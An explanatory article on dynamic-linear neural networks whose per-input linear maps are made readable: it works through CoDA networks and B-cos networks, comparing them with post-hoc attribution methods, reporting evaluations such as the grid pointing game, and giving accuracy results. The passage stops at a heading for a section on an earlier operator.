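# Dynamic-linear neural networks designed so that each input's linear map can be read by people

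## Linear maps that change with the input

A dynamic-linear neural network is one whose output for any input x equals W(x)x, where W(x) is a matrix that changes with the input. An ordinary linear model uses the same matrix for every input, which makes it easy to analyze but too weak for a task like naming the animal in a photograph. A dynamic-linear network can be strong enough for such tasks, and for each photograph a single matrix still accounts for the whole output.

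In most networks, that table looks like static when drawn as a picture. A group at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken set out to build networks in which it looks like the animal. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele published the first design in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* (2021) and a simpler one, which fits into standard image models, in *B-cos Networks* (2022).

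Dynamic-linear networks are designed to make a model's decisions explainable. In his doctoral thesis, *Towards Designing Inherently Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Böhle (2024) asks which input features mattered most for a given decision. He wants an answer that accurately describes what the model computes, which he calls faithfulness, and that a person can understand. Many answers meet only one of these requirements. For example, a complete list of a network's weights is accurate, but a person couldn't use it to understand the decision.

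### Splitting a score into contributions

Suppose a toy classifier takes in three pixels, with brightness x = (0.9, 0.2, 0.5), and scores the class "cat" with the weights (2, −1, 3). The score is

2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.5 = 1.8 − 0.2 + 1.5 = 3.1

and that line is already the explanation. The first pixel added 1.8, the second took away 0.2, the third added 1.5. A second class, "dog", with weights (−1, 4, 1), gets −0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.4, so the classifier answers "cat". Stacking the two rows of weights gives a matrix W with two rows and three columns, and Wx = (3.1, 0.4). Scores like these, before the classifier turns them into probabilities, go by the name of logits.

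The contribution map for a class is the elementwise product of that class's row with the input, here (1.8, −0.2, 1.5) for "cat". In a colour image, each pixel has one entry per colour channel, and adding these up gives one number per pixel, which makes a heatmap. The map is complete, meaning that its entries add up exactly to the logit they explain. An input entry of zero contributes nothing, whatever its weight, so a black pixel stored as zero can never appear in the map.

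A deep network passes its input through many layers. Suppose each layer multiplies whatever it receives by a matrix, and the matrix depends on what it receives. With three layers,

a₁ = W₁(x) x, a₂ = W₂(a₁) a₁, output = W₃(a₂) a₂

and substituting each line into the next gives

output = W₃(a₂) W₂(a₁) W₁(x) x = W(x) x

For a given x, all three matrices contain fixed numbers, so multiplying them gives a single matrix W(x), the per-input map. The same is true with more layers. Böhle and colleagues called this property "dynamic linear" and pointed out that the multiplication can stop at any layer, so a unit in the middle of the network gets a contribution map just as a class does. The property also holds with convolutions, the sliding filters of image networks, because a convolution is a matrix multiplication with constraints on the weights.

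For a single x, many matrices give the same output, so the equation alone does not determine W(x). W(x) is defined as the product of the matrices that the layers apply for that input.

### Ordinary networks have such a map already

Most image networks were never meant to be dynamic-linear, and many of them very nearly are. The standard non-linear step in them is the ReLU, which lets positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a network with two inputs and two such units:

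h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ + 1)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 4)

output = 2h₁ + 3h₂

A unit that is on passes its value through unchanged and a unit that is off passes zero, so the output for any given input is a weighted sum over the units that are on. With only h₁ on, the weights on the two inputs are 2 × (1, −1) = (2, −2). With both on, they are (2, −2) + 3 × (1, 2) = (5, 4). The constants +1 and −4 inside the units are bias terms. They produce a term b(x) that also depends on which units are on, so the full formula is W(x)x + b(x).

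| Input | Units on | W(x) | W(x)x | b(x) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | h₁ | (2, −2) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (1.9, 1) | h₁ | (2, −2) | 1.8 | 2 | 3.8 |
| (2.1, 1) | both | (5, 4) | 14.5 | −10 | 4.5 |
| (3, 1) | both | (5, 4) | 19 | −10 | 9 |

In the first row, the contributions of 2 and −2 cancel, so the entire output comes from the bias. A heatmap of those contributions would show W(x)x correctly but explain none of the output. Srinivas and Fleuret proved in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) that a ReLU network without biases equals its gradient times its input, while one with biases needs extra terms. These terms can be large. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports a case where the bias part alone correctly classified over 30% of test images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

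The gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input entry changes, appears in that theorem because a ReLU network is linear as long as the same units stay on, and the gradient of a linear function is its weights. In other dynamic-linear networks, the gradient can differ from the weights the network applies. For example, many language models use the function x × sigmoid(x), where the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At x = 2 the sigmoid is 0.88, so the function multiplies its input by 0.88 and returns 1.76. The gradient at that point is 1.09, because the sigmoid grows along with x, and multiplying the input by 1.09 would give 2.18 instead of 1.76. W(x) should therefore contain the multiplier, not the gradient. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) makes the same distinction between a gradient and the linear map a network applies.

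In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) separated the linear and non-linear parts of full-sized language models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. He fixed the non-linear factors at their values for one input text: the multipliers in the activation functions, the variance in the normalisation layers, and the attention weights, which set how much each word draws on the others. The rest of the computation was then linear. The resulting matrices reproduced the model's output vector with a relative error of around one in a million at 32-bit precision, but they hold only for that text.

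Even networks that were not designed to be explainable have an exact linear map, or an exact linear map plus a bias, for every input. An exact map is therefore not enough to explain a network.

### Exact and unreadable

The map does not look like an explanation of the output. Smilkov and colleagues noted in *SmoothGrad* (2017) that the gradient of a class score tends to be stronger around the object but typically looks noisy when shown as an image.

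In the table above, moving the first input from 1.9 to 2.1 raises the output only from 3.8 to 4.5, but the weight on the second input jumps from −2 to 4 because one unit switches on. A real network has many such units, and nearby inputs switch different ones on or off.

*Differential Functionalism* (2026) measured how the similarity between gradients at neighbouring inputs changes with depth. It used networks with random weights, one input, one output and 200 ReLU units per layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. Neighbouring gradients were almost perfectly correlated at a depth of 2 layers. At 24 layers they were uncorrelated, and the plot looked like white noise. About half the units are on for any input, and the gradient changes because different inputs turn on different units. The overlap that keeps neighbouring gradients similar shrinks exponentially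 with depth.

Those networks had not been trained, and training could in principle restore some order. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers that differed only in how much the corner of the ReLU was rounded off. On Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, the gradients contained more fine-grained noise when the corner was sharper. The researchers interpret this noise as real information about the network, reflecting its reliance on very fine detail, sometimes on individual pixels. On this view, smoothing the gradient image afterwards explains a different, smoother function, and they measure the difference as an "explanation gap".

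Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, had argued the opposite, that noisy gradient maps can be misleading. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 after replacing the upper left corner of every training image with a 10 × 10 patch of random pixels. The patch carried no information about the class and barely changed test accuracy, yet the gradient on it was clearly non-zero.

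This is a good experiment, but "untruthful" seems like the wrong word for what it found. A non-zero gradient on the patch means that the score does shift when those pixels shift, so the map correctly shows that the network is using irrelevant features. Kim and colleagues partly acknowledge this, since they hypothesize that networks fail to filter out such features in the forward pass. They went on to filter the explanation, but one could also conclude that the network needs fixing.

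### Weights that cancel instead of matching

Switching units are only part of the problem, because even a single linear classifier without them can have weights that look nothing like what it detects. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) showed this with two inputs in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, building on earlier work by Haufe and colleagues.

Suppose we want to recover a quantity y from two inputs. The data contain y along the direction (1, 0) and an unrelated distractor ε along (1, 1), so x = (y + ε, ε). The weights (1, −1) recover y exactly for every y and ε, because they subtract the second input from the first. For example, if y = 0.5 and ε = 3, then x = (3.5, 3) and 3.5 − 3 = 0.5.

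The signal points along (1, 0) and the weights point along (1, −1). They differ because the weights must also cancel the distractor, which requires them to be perpendicular to it. If the distractor's direction changes to (2, 1), the right weights become (1, −2), even though the signal has not changed. If the signal's direction changes instead, the weights only need rescaling. The direction of the weight vector therefore depends largely on the distractor. When the only distractor is unpatterned noise, the smallest weight vector that recovers the signal points along it, but Kindermans and colleagues found evidence that structured distractors are usually present in real networks. In VGG-16, a standard image classifier, a direction estimated from data captured more of the information in each neuron's input than the neuron's own weight vector did.

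The contribution map has the same problem. In the example it is (3.5, −3). Both contributions are large relative to the output of 0.5, and one is assigned to an input that contains no information about y. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same two-input construction and notes that the problem also affects the common explanation methods for non-linear models.

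Variables like the second input are called suppressors, and they occur in ordinary data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Baseline blood pressure changes with age, so a good model corrects for this by giving age a weight. Lighting and weather can be suppressors in photographs.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that such examples refute the common view that linear models are easy to interpret. That criticism is fair against anyone who reads a weight as evidence about the world. But the contributions still describe the model's arithmetic correctly. Setting the second input to zero raises the output from 0.5 to 3.5, so the model does depend on it. The map shows what the model did with each input, but not where in the input the evidence lay, which is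 what a person looking at a heatmap usually wants to know.

The networks from Saarbrücken make the two answers coincide by changing the network. The explanation is still the plain W(x), but the weights are constrained so that a unit can give a large output only if its weight vector points in roughly the same direction as its input. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors is the alignment. For the perfect solution above, the alignment between (1, −1) and (3.5, 3) is about 0.08, so the vectors are nearly at right angles. A network that needs high alignment to produce confident scores cannot rely on such weights, and training moves it towards weights that resemble the patterns it is detecting. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) presents this as a reply to Kindermans and colleagues, who had left the network alone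 and estimated the signal separately from data. Adversarial training, which trains on inputs altered to fool the network, can also produce aligned weights, as can an added term in the training loss, but Böhle and colleagues chose to build the alignment requirement into the architecture.

### Explaining a finished model

The more common approach is post-hoc attribution, which computes importance scores for a trained network without changing it. The new designs have to outperform these methods. Input×Gradient multiplies each input entry by its gradient, which on a ReLU network without biases gives exactly the contribution map. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input, often a black image, to the real input, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two. GradCAM weights the feature maps of a late convolutional layer by their gradients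 and adds them into a coarse heatmap. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass the score backwards layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among its inputs, and DeepLIFT measures everything relative to a reference input. LIME, RISE and occlusion alter or cover parts of the image and record how the score changes, without using the network's internals.

These methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The paper traces much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline. For Integrated Gradients, completeness means that the attributions add up to the output minus the output at the baseline, so a different baseline gives a different explanation. A network that computes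 W(x)x with no bias returns zero for an input of zero, and its contributions add up to the output itself. This removes the choice of baseline by fixing the reference at zero.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, point out that people usually apply GradCAM at the last convolutional layer, where it explains only a small final part of the network. This is much easier than explaining the whole network from the pixels up. When they compared methods at the same layer, some of the apparent differences in quality disappeared.

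### The grid pointing game

Explanations of a network's decisions are hard to compare because nobody has a list of the true reasons to check them against. One substitute is to check whether the heatmap falls on the object. Böhle objects that this test assumes the network uses the object, when the explanation is meant to show what the network uses. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate heatmap would highlight the water and score poorly.

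The grid pointing game, which Böhle and colleagues adapted from an earlier pointing test, avoids drawing a line between object and background. It joins n × n images of different classes into one large image and runs the network on the whole. The images are ones that the network classifies correctly and with high confidence on their own, so each cell contains something that suffices for its class, be it boat or water. For every class in the grid, the localisation score is

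L = (positive attribution for the class inside its own cell) ÷ (positive attribution for the class in the whole grid)

If a method assigns 50 units of positive attribution for "boat" and 30 of them fall on the boat image, the score is 0.6. A perfect score is 1. Attribution spread evenly over an n × n grid scores 1/n², which is 1/9 on a 3 × 3 grid and 1/4 on a 2 × 2 grid, so scores from the two grid sizes are not directly comparable.

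The formula excludes negative attribution, so when a map alternates between positive and negative values from pixel to pixel, the negative values do not offset the positive ones. To account for this, Böhle and colleagues (2023) averaged the maps over small windows before scoring, using 15 × 15 pixels for ImageNet and 3 × 3 for CIFAR-10. They did not average GradCAM's maps, which are already coarse. They usually used 500 grids of 3 × 3 images, as did *How to Probe* (2025). Rao and colleagues used 2 × 2 grids and included only images classified with at least 99% confidence.

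Even then, the score for the class in one cell can depend on other cells. Rao and colleagues show a grid with two dog breeds in opposite corners, where the score for one breed draws on features of the other, so an accurate explanation loses points for showing this.

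## Convolutional dynamic alignment networks

Three years before the first design from Saarbrücken, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, had already tried to make an input-dependent linear map readable. Their self-explaining networks compute

f(x) = θ(x)ᵀh(x)

where h(x) is a short list of concepts that the network detects in the input, and θ(x) holds one coefficient per concept. A neural network computes the coefficients afresh for each input. The concepts can also be the raw input entries, h(x) = x, and then θ(x) is the per-input map.

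The equation alone guarantees very little. Take the function f(x) = x₁x₂. The coefficients θ(x) = (x₂, 0) reproduce it for every input, and at x = (2, 3) they credit the whole output of 6 to the first entry. The gradient at that point is (3, 2), so the second entry matters too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore added a penalty to the training loss:

‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖

J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the concepts with respect to the input. When the concepts are the raw inputs, J(x) is the identity matrix, and the penalty is the distance between the gradient and the coefficients, which is 2 in the example. By the product rule, the gradient equals the coefficients plus a term for how they change with x. The penalty therefore pushes the network towards coefficients that change slowly, so that the network behaves like a linear model around each input. A factor λ sets the strength of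 the penalty.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, test accuracy was 99.11% without the penalty and 98.7% at its strongest setting. On tabular data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found a trade-off between stable coefficients and accuracy, although the penalty often raised accuracy. Their network reached 78.56% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The concepts were of some use in explaining its errors there. When the network labelled a deer as a ship, the coefficients suggested that the blue background had counted against "deer". Böhle and colleagues later listed the network's CIFAR-10 accuracy as 78.5%, next to 93.6% for ResNet-56, an ordinary image network. The comparison does not control for size, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola considered their figure normal for such a small network.

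Slowly changing coefficients also may not resemble anything recognizable. In the earlier two-input example, the weights (1, −1) cancelled the distractor. These weights are constant, so their penalty is zero, but they don't point in the direction of the signal.

### The dynamic alignment unit

Böhle and colleagues kept the linear form and replaced the penalty with a limit on the length of the weight vector. Their building block, the dynamic alignment unit (DAU), computes

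w(x) = g(ABx + b)

DAU(x) = w(x)ᵀx

The unit computes its weights w(x) from its input x, then applies them to x. If x has d entries, the matrix B compresses them to r numbers, where r is the rank of the unit, and the matrix A expands these back to d. The vector b is trainable, and g changes the length of the result but not its direction. A low rank keeps the unit small. For example, a 3 × 3 filter over 16 channels has d = 144, so a full matrix from x to w(x) would have 20,736 entries, while A and B at rank 32 have 9,216 in total.

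The vector b only influences the weights, so the output is still w(x)ᵀx. It doesn't add a separate term that the linear map fails to capture, as biases do in ReLU networks.

Böhle and colleagues mainly studied two versions of g:

L2(u) = u / ‖u‖

SQ(u) = L2(u) × ‖u‖² / (1 + ‖u‖²)

For u = (3, 4), which has length 5, L2 returns (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1, and SQ returns a vector of length 0.96 in the same direction. For u = (0.3, 0.4), L2 again returns (0.6, 0.8), but SQ returns a vector of length 0.2. SQ gave slightly better accuracy on average, and Böhle and colleagues attribute this to SQ not scaling up short vectors.

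Under both versions the weight vector is never longer than 1, which limits the output:

DAU(x) = ‖w(x)‖ ‖x‖ cos(angle between w(x) and x) ≤ ‖x‖

An ordinary linear unit can produce a larger output by having larger weights, whatever their direction. A DAU can do so only by turning its weights towards the input. In the distractor example, the input (3.5, 3) has length 4.61. Weights of length 1 along (1, −1) give an output of 0.35, while weights of the same length along the input give 4.61. The unit can still compute the difference between the two entries, but a loss that rewards large outputs pushes its weights towards the input's direction instead.

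### Why the unit stores frequent patterns

Perfect alignment would be easy without the limit on rank. If AB were the identity matrix, w(x) would point along x for every x. The unit would be useless because its output would be the length of x regardless of what x contained. A low rank limits the weights to a few directions, which training has to select.

In the L2 version with rank 1 and b = 0, ABx always lies along one fixed direction a, so the unit's largest possible output is |aᵀx|, the length of the part of x that lies along a. Maximising the average output over a dataset therefore means choosing the direction that the inputs share most. Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method for finding the main directions in a dataset, does nearly the same thing but maximises the average squared length. At rank r, maximising the average output selects an r-dimensional space in the same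 way. Böhle and colleagues proved that a DAU with maximal average output solves a low-rank approximation problem that aims to reproduce the directions of the data points but not their lengths.

The chosen patterns appear as eigenvectors of AB, vectors that the matrix stretches without turning. The output reaches its limit only when x is an eigenvector with a positive stretch factor, because ABx then points along x and the cosine is 1. Böhle and colleagues tested this with three MNIST digits. They made 3,072 copies with added Gaussian noise and trained a rank-3 unit to maximise its output over them. The three eigenvectors of AB looked like the original digits. Noise points in a different direction in each copy, so storing it would not have raised the average output.

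For classification, a DAU must store patterns that distinguish a class, not just common ones. The simplest classifier is a single layer with one DAU per class, trained to raise the correct unit's output and lower the others. Böhle and colleagues trained one on noisy MNIST and examined a "3" that it had misclassified as a "5". The weights of the "3" unit were negative on an overlong stroke at the top of the digit. The background noise, which is unrelated to the class, did not appear in the weights.

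### Stacking, saturation and temperature

A convolutional dynamic alignment network, or CoDA network, stacks layers in which every filter is a DAU. The 2021 networks had nine such layers followed by a sum over image positions, without the usual aids, such as residual connections or batch normalisation. Böhle describes how treating the DAUs' computed weights as constants lets a single backward pass, which normally computes gradients, extract the network's linear map for a given input.

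A DAU's output cannot exceed the length of its input, so the network's output has an upper bound that depends on the architecture and the image but not on the trained parameters. The output can get close to this bound only if alignment is good in every layer. This is the main reason to expect readable maps, but it does not establish how high training will push the outputs.

The choice of loss function strongly affects alignment. Böhle and colleagues used binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. A sigmoid turns each logit z into a probability, and for the correct class, the gradient that raises z has size 1 − sigmoid(z). This is 0.5 at z = 0 but only 0.007 at z = 5, where the probability is 99.3%. As z grows, the loss saturates and the training pressure to align the weights with the input disappears.

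Suppose the ceiling for some image is 50. An output of 5 is a tenth of that, so badly aligned weights can reach it, and training then has almost no reason to improve them. The remedy is to divide the output by a constant T, the temperature:

logit = W(x)x / T + b₀

With T = 10, the network needs an output of 50 to get the same 5 from the first term, which requires perfect alignment. A higher temperature lowers the maximum logits, so training keeps pushing the network toward alignment for longer. The temperature was 1,000 for the CIFAR-10 network whose maps Böhle and colleagues evaluated, 6,400 for TinyImageNet and 100,000 for a network trained on part of ImageNet. The map does not account for the constant b₀, which is fixed and the same for every image.

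Böhle and colleagues also tried penalising the average absolute size of the entries of W(x) directly. This needs two extra passes through the network, so they did it only on CIFAR-10. Without the penalty, the networks' maps were hard to interpret, but even a weak penalty made them much sharper. All of these networks were made of DAUs, so the limit on the weights does not produce alignment by itself, but only allows the training objective to enforce it. Strong penalties improved localisation further but made the predictions more brittle when pixels were removed.

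### Six channels per pixel

A limit set by the length of the input favours bright pixels. A white pixel stored as (1, 1, 1) is a long vector that can contribute a lot, while a black one contributes nothing, even if the class is "black cat". The CoDA networks therefore take in each pixel together with its negative:

[r, g, b, 1 − r, 1 − g, 1 − b]

Black becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and white becomes (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), both with length 1.73. The correction is incomplete, since a medium grey has six entries of 0.5 and a length of 1.22, but no colour has a length near zero any more.

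In their 2022 paper, Böhle and colleagues gave a second reason for this encoding. With three channels, a dark red (0.2, 0, 0) and a bright red (0.8, 0, 0) point in the same direction and differ only in length. With six channels they point in different directions, so the direction alone determines the colour. This makes it possible to draw the weights themselves as a colour picture.

### Accuracy in 2021

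| Dataset | CoDA network | Accuracy | Conventional networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 million parameters | 92.6 to 93.8% | ResNet-56: 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 with extra augmentation | 28 million | 96.5% | WideResNet-28-2: 95.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 62 million | 54.4% | ResNet-34: 52.0%, VGG-16: 52.2% |
| TinyImageNet with extra augmentation | 62 million | 58.4% | VGG-16: 56.4% |
| 100 ImageNet classes | 48 million | 76.5% | ResNet-50: 79.2% |

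Augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of the images. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller pictures and 200 classes.

These results are far better than those of the self-explaining networks and seem roughly level with those of ordinary networks of the time. Most of the comparisons are loose, however, because Böhle and colleagues took the conventional networks' figures from other publications, which used different training procedures. They also say their list of conventional results is meant as a gauge, not as the state of the art, and one WideResNet on it reached 63.8% on TinyImageNet. The parameter counts Böhle added in his thesis make the CoDA networks look less efficient. ResNet-110 came within about three points of the best CoDA result on TinyImageNet with 2 million parameters instead of 62 million.

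The comparison on 100 ImageNet classes is the fairest, because Böhle and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 themselves with the same procedure as the CoDA network. All four of their ResNet-50 runs beat the CoDA network, by 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points. They could not tune either design properly because the CoDA networks took so long to train.

### Do the maps find the right pixels?

Böhle and colleagues tested the contribution maps with the grid pointing game on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. The maps localised the classes better than every post-hoc method they applied to the same network, including GradCAM, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and occlusion. Input×Gradient also performed worse than the maps, because the gradient of a CoDA network differs from the weights it applies.

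The contribution maps of the CoDA network had better localisation scores than post-hoc methods, even when Böhle and colleagues ran those methods on a pretrained ResNet-56 with 93.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They included the ResNet because people developed those methods for ordinary networks, which might explain the methods' poor results on CoDA networks.

The pixel-removal test checks whether the map ranks pixels by their effect on the prediction. It blanks out pixels one at a time, starting with those the map rates least important, until a quarter of the image is gone. If the ranking is right, the probability of the class should hold steady or even rise at first, as pixels that counted against the class disappear. An exact map satisfies completeness but can still fail this test, because W(x) describes the sum for the intact image, and the network computes a different W(x) once a pixel is removed.

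The contribution maps did well on both datasets. Only occlusion matched them, and it has an advantage in this test because it works by covering pixels and measuring the effect. When Böhle and colleagues removed the most important pixels first, the probability fell fastest with the contribution maps' ranking. They prefer to remove the least important pixels first, because deleting the most important regions creates artefacts where the network is most sensitive.

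They also replaced the trained layers with random ones, starting at the output and working back, and the maps changed with every layer replaced. If a method's heatmaps stay the same under this test, they cannot be explaining what the network has learned.

In the most useful experiment, Böhle compared CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in temperature (T), using six values from 10 to 5,000. Localisation and pixel-removal results improved as T rose, while accuracy fell slightly, from 93.6% at T = 10 to 93.2% at T = 1,000. Every one of these networks has an exact linear map, so exactness cannot explain why some of the maps are better than others, and alignment pressure is the natural explanation.

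However, a higher temperature produces a different network, which may simply rely on features that are more specific to each class. That would raise the localisation score without making the explanation any more accurate. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021) raise this possibility themselves in *Optimising for Interpretability*, an extended version of the first paper, when comparing networks with different versions of g, and it applies equally to the temperature results.

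### The cost of computing weights

A trained CoDA network classifies images about as fast as a typical ResNet, according to Böhle and colleagues, but training is much slower. A DAU computes a new weight vector at each position in the image, whereas an ordinary filter uses the same weights at every position. In the second layer of the small CIFAR-10 network, 16 units each need 144 weights at each of 32 × 32 positions, or about 2.4 million weights per image, compared with 2,304 in the corresponding ordinary layer. For this reason, the first paper had no result for the full ImageNet dataset.

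The extended version introduced a cheaper unit. Measuring the length of w(x) requires computing w(x) first, so Böhle and colleagues divided by an upper limit on the length instead. Without b, this rests on the inequality

‖ABx‖ ≤ ‖A‖ ‖Bx‖

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A. The output becomes

(Bx)ᵀ(Aᵀx) / (‖A‖ ‖Bx‖)

Both Bx and Aᵀx have only r entries, so the unit's output can be computed without explicitly forming the d weights. The implicit weight vector still has length at most 1, and large outputs still require alignment. In a test with ImageNet images and about 8,000 training steps, memory use fell from 30.0 to 9.7 gigabytes and the time from 14.1 to 8.7 minutes. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.0% with 7 million parameters. The small gain in accuracy probably comes from giving each unit its own matrix B, whereas the original networks shared one across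 each layer to save memory.

Böhle and colleagues also replaced the six fixed channels with a small trainable layer that turns each 3 × 3 patch into 32 numbers. Accuracy was 94.1% and localisation remained good, but the contributions now belonged to patches rather than pixels. Blanking out the patches rated least important left the prediction stable, as it should, but blanking out the pixels at their centres lowered the class probability faster. A heatmap of these patch contributions looks just like a pixel map and is easy to misread as one.

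### Hybrids with ordinary networks

The extended version includes results on the full ImageNet dataset, but only for hybrids. Böhle and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-50 and replaced its last layers, one segment at a time, with DAU layers. Accuracy fell from 76.1% for the original to 74.7% with two segments replaced and 71.4% with five. On CIFAR-10, hybrids based on ResNet-56 scored 93.4 to 93.8%, compared with 93.4% for the original.

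The hybrids also test the alignment idea within a single network. Böhle and colleagues split each hybrid at several depths, computed how much each position at that depth contributed to the logit, and evaluated these contribution maps with the grid pointing game. Localisation was good when only DAU layers lay between the split and the output, but dropped once the explained part included a ResNet segment. The ResNet's bias terms may account for some of the drop, but the pattern is what one would expect if a linear map is readable only where training has aligned the weights.

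Böhle and colleagues define a network's "interpretable depth" as the depth down to which its maps still localise well. They suggest that users could choose this depth, giving up some detail in the explanation for more accuracy. On ImageNet, even the hybrid with five replaced segments kept a conventional front end, so its readable maps applied to features that a ResNet had computed rather than to the pixels. In 2022, Böhle and colleagues replaced the DAU with a simpler unit and obtained readable maps from pixels to classes on the full dataset.

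## The B-cos transformation

A dynamic alignment unit computes a new weight vector for every input, which made the CoDA networks slow to train. In *B-cos Networks*, Böhle and colleagues went back to units with one fixed weight vector each. Only a single scaling factor per unit depends on the input, and it shrinks the output when the weights and the input point in different directions.

### From the dot product to B-cos

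An ordinary unit computes the dot product of its weights and its input, which is a product of three factors:

wᵀx = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(x, w)

The last factor is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, the alignment. An ordinary unit can therefore produce a large output with long weights, a long input or good alignment. The B-cos transformation rescales the weights to length 1, written ŵ, so that their length no longer matters. It also raises the size of the cosine to a power B and keeps its sign:

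B-cos(x; w) = ‖x‖ × |cos(x, ŵ)|^B × (sign of the cosine)

Because ŵᵀx equals ‖x‖ cos(x, ŵ), moving one cosine factor out of the power gives an equivalent formula:

B-cos(x; w) = |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1) × ŵᵀx

The B-cos transformation is an ordinary linear unit multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. That number depends on B, which the designer chooses before training. When B = 1, the number is always 1, so the unit is linear.

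Suppose a B-cos unit has weights w = (1, 0) and receives the input x = (3, 4), which has length 5. The linear output is 3 and the cosine of the angle between w and x is 3/5 = 0.6, so at B = 2 the unit returns 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The dot product of (0.6, 0) and (3, 4) is also 1.8, so for this input the unit acts like a linear unit with weights (0.6, 0).

### Multiplying out two layers

A second unit in the layer has weights (0.6, 0.8), which point in the same direction as x. Its linear output is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 and its cosine is 1, so it returns 5. For this input, the layer applies a matrix with the rows (0.6, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and outputs a = (1.8, 5).

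A unit in the next layer has weights (0.8, 0.6). Its input a has length 5.314, so the calculation is

linear output = 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.44

cosine = 4.44 / 5.314 = 0.8355

output = 0.8355 × 4.44 = 3.71

Its effective weights are 0.8355 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.6684, 0.5013). Multiplying them by the first layer's matrix gives the per-input map:

W(x) = (0.6684 × 0.6 + 0.5013 × 0.6, 0.5013 × 0.8) = (0.7018, 0.4010)

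The contributions are 0.7018 × 3 = 2.11 and 0.4010 × 4 = 1.60, and they add up to 3.71, the network's output. The same multiplication works for any number of layers.

A B-cos unit can only scale one fixed vector, whereas the weights computed by a CoDA unit can change direction from one input to the next. Each B-cos unit therefore stores a single pattern, and the variety in W(x) comes from combining many units over many layers.

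### The effect of a larger B

The output of a B-cos unit never exceeds ‖x‖, and it reaches that limit only when the weights point in the same direction as the input. A larger B doesn't change the limit but lowers the output at every other angle. The table gives the output as a share of ‖x‖.

| Angle between weights and input | B = 1 | B = 1.25 | B = 2 | B = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
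| 30° | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 80° | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

This matters for weights that cancel a distractor. In the earlier example, the weights (1, −1) removed the distractor, but when scaled to length 1, their output was about 13 times smaller than that of weights of the same length pointing along the input. At B = 2, their output falls from 0.35 to 0.027, and the ratio rises to 170.

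Böhle and colleagues illustrate the effect of B with a single unit and two small classification problems. Both problems contain the same cluster of red points but differ in where the other class lies. With B = 1, the best weights differ greatly between the problems, because a linear classifier has to separate the red points from the other class. As B grows, the best weights in both problems turn towards the centre of the red cluster. The unit then classifies a point as red if it resembles the weight vector, so a person can read the weights as a typical red point.

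### Non-linearity and MaxOut

Ordinary networks need a non-linear step such as the ReLU between layers, because two fixed matrices in a row amount to one fixed matrix. B-cos layers with B above 1 are already non-linear. At B = 2, the unit with weights (1, 0) returns 1.8 for both (3, 4) and (3, −4). If the unit were linear, it would return 3.6 for their sum, (6, 0), but it returns 6 because (6, 0) points exactly along its weights.

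Böhle and colleagues added a further non-linear step, called MaxOut, to most of their 2022 networks. Each neuron consists of two B-cos units with separate weights and passes on the larger of their outputs. For example, if the units have weights (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), they return 1.8 and 5 for the input (3, 4). The neuron passes on 5, and its row in the matrix is (0.6, 0.8). For the input (4, −3), the units return 3.2 and 0, so the neuron passes on 3.2 and its row is (0.8, 0).

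With MaxOut, the network remains dynamic-linear, and a neuron can still produce a large output only if one of its weight vectors aligns well with the input. Both properties also hold with ReLU, but networks with MaxOut were much easier to train. Böhle and colleagues suspect this is because ReLU units can get stuck at zero. Using more than two MaxOut units per neuron brought no benefit in their early experiments.

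### An earlier version of the operator

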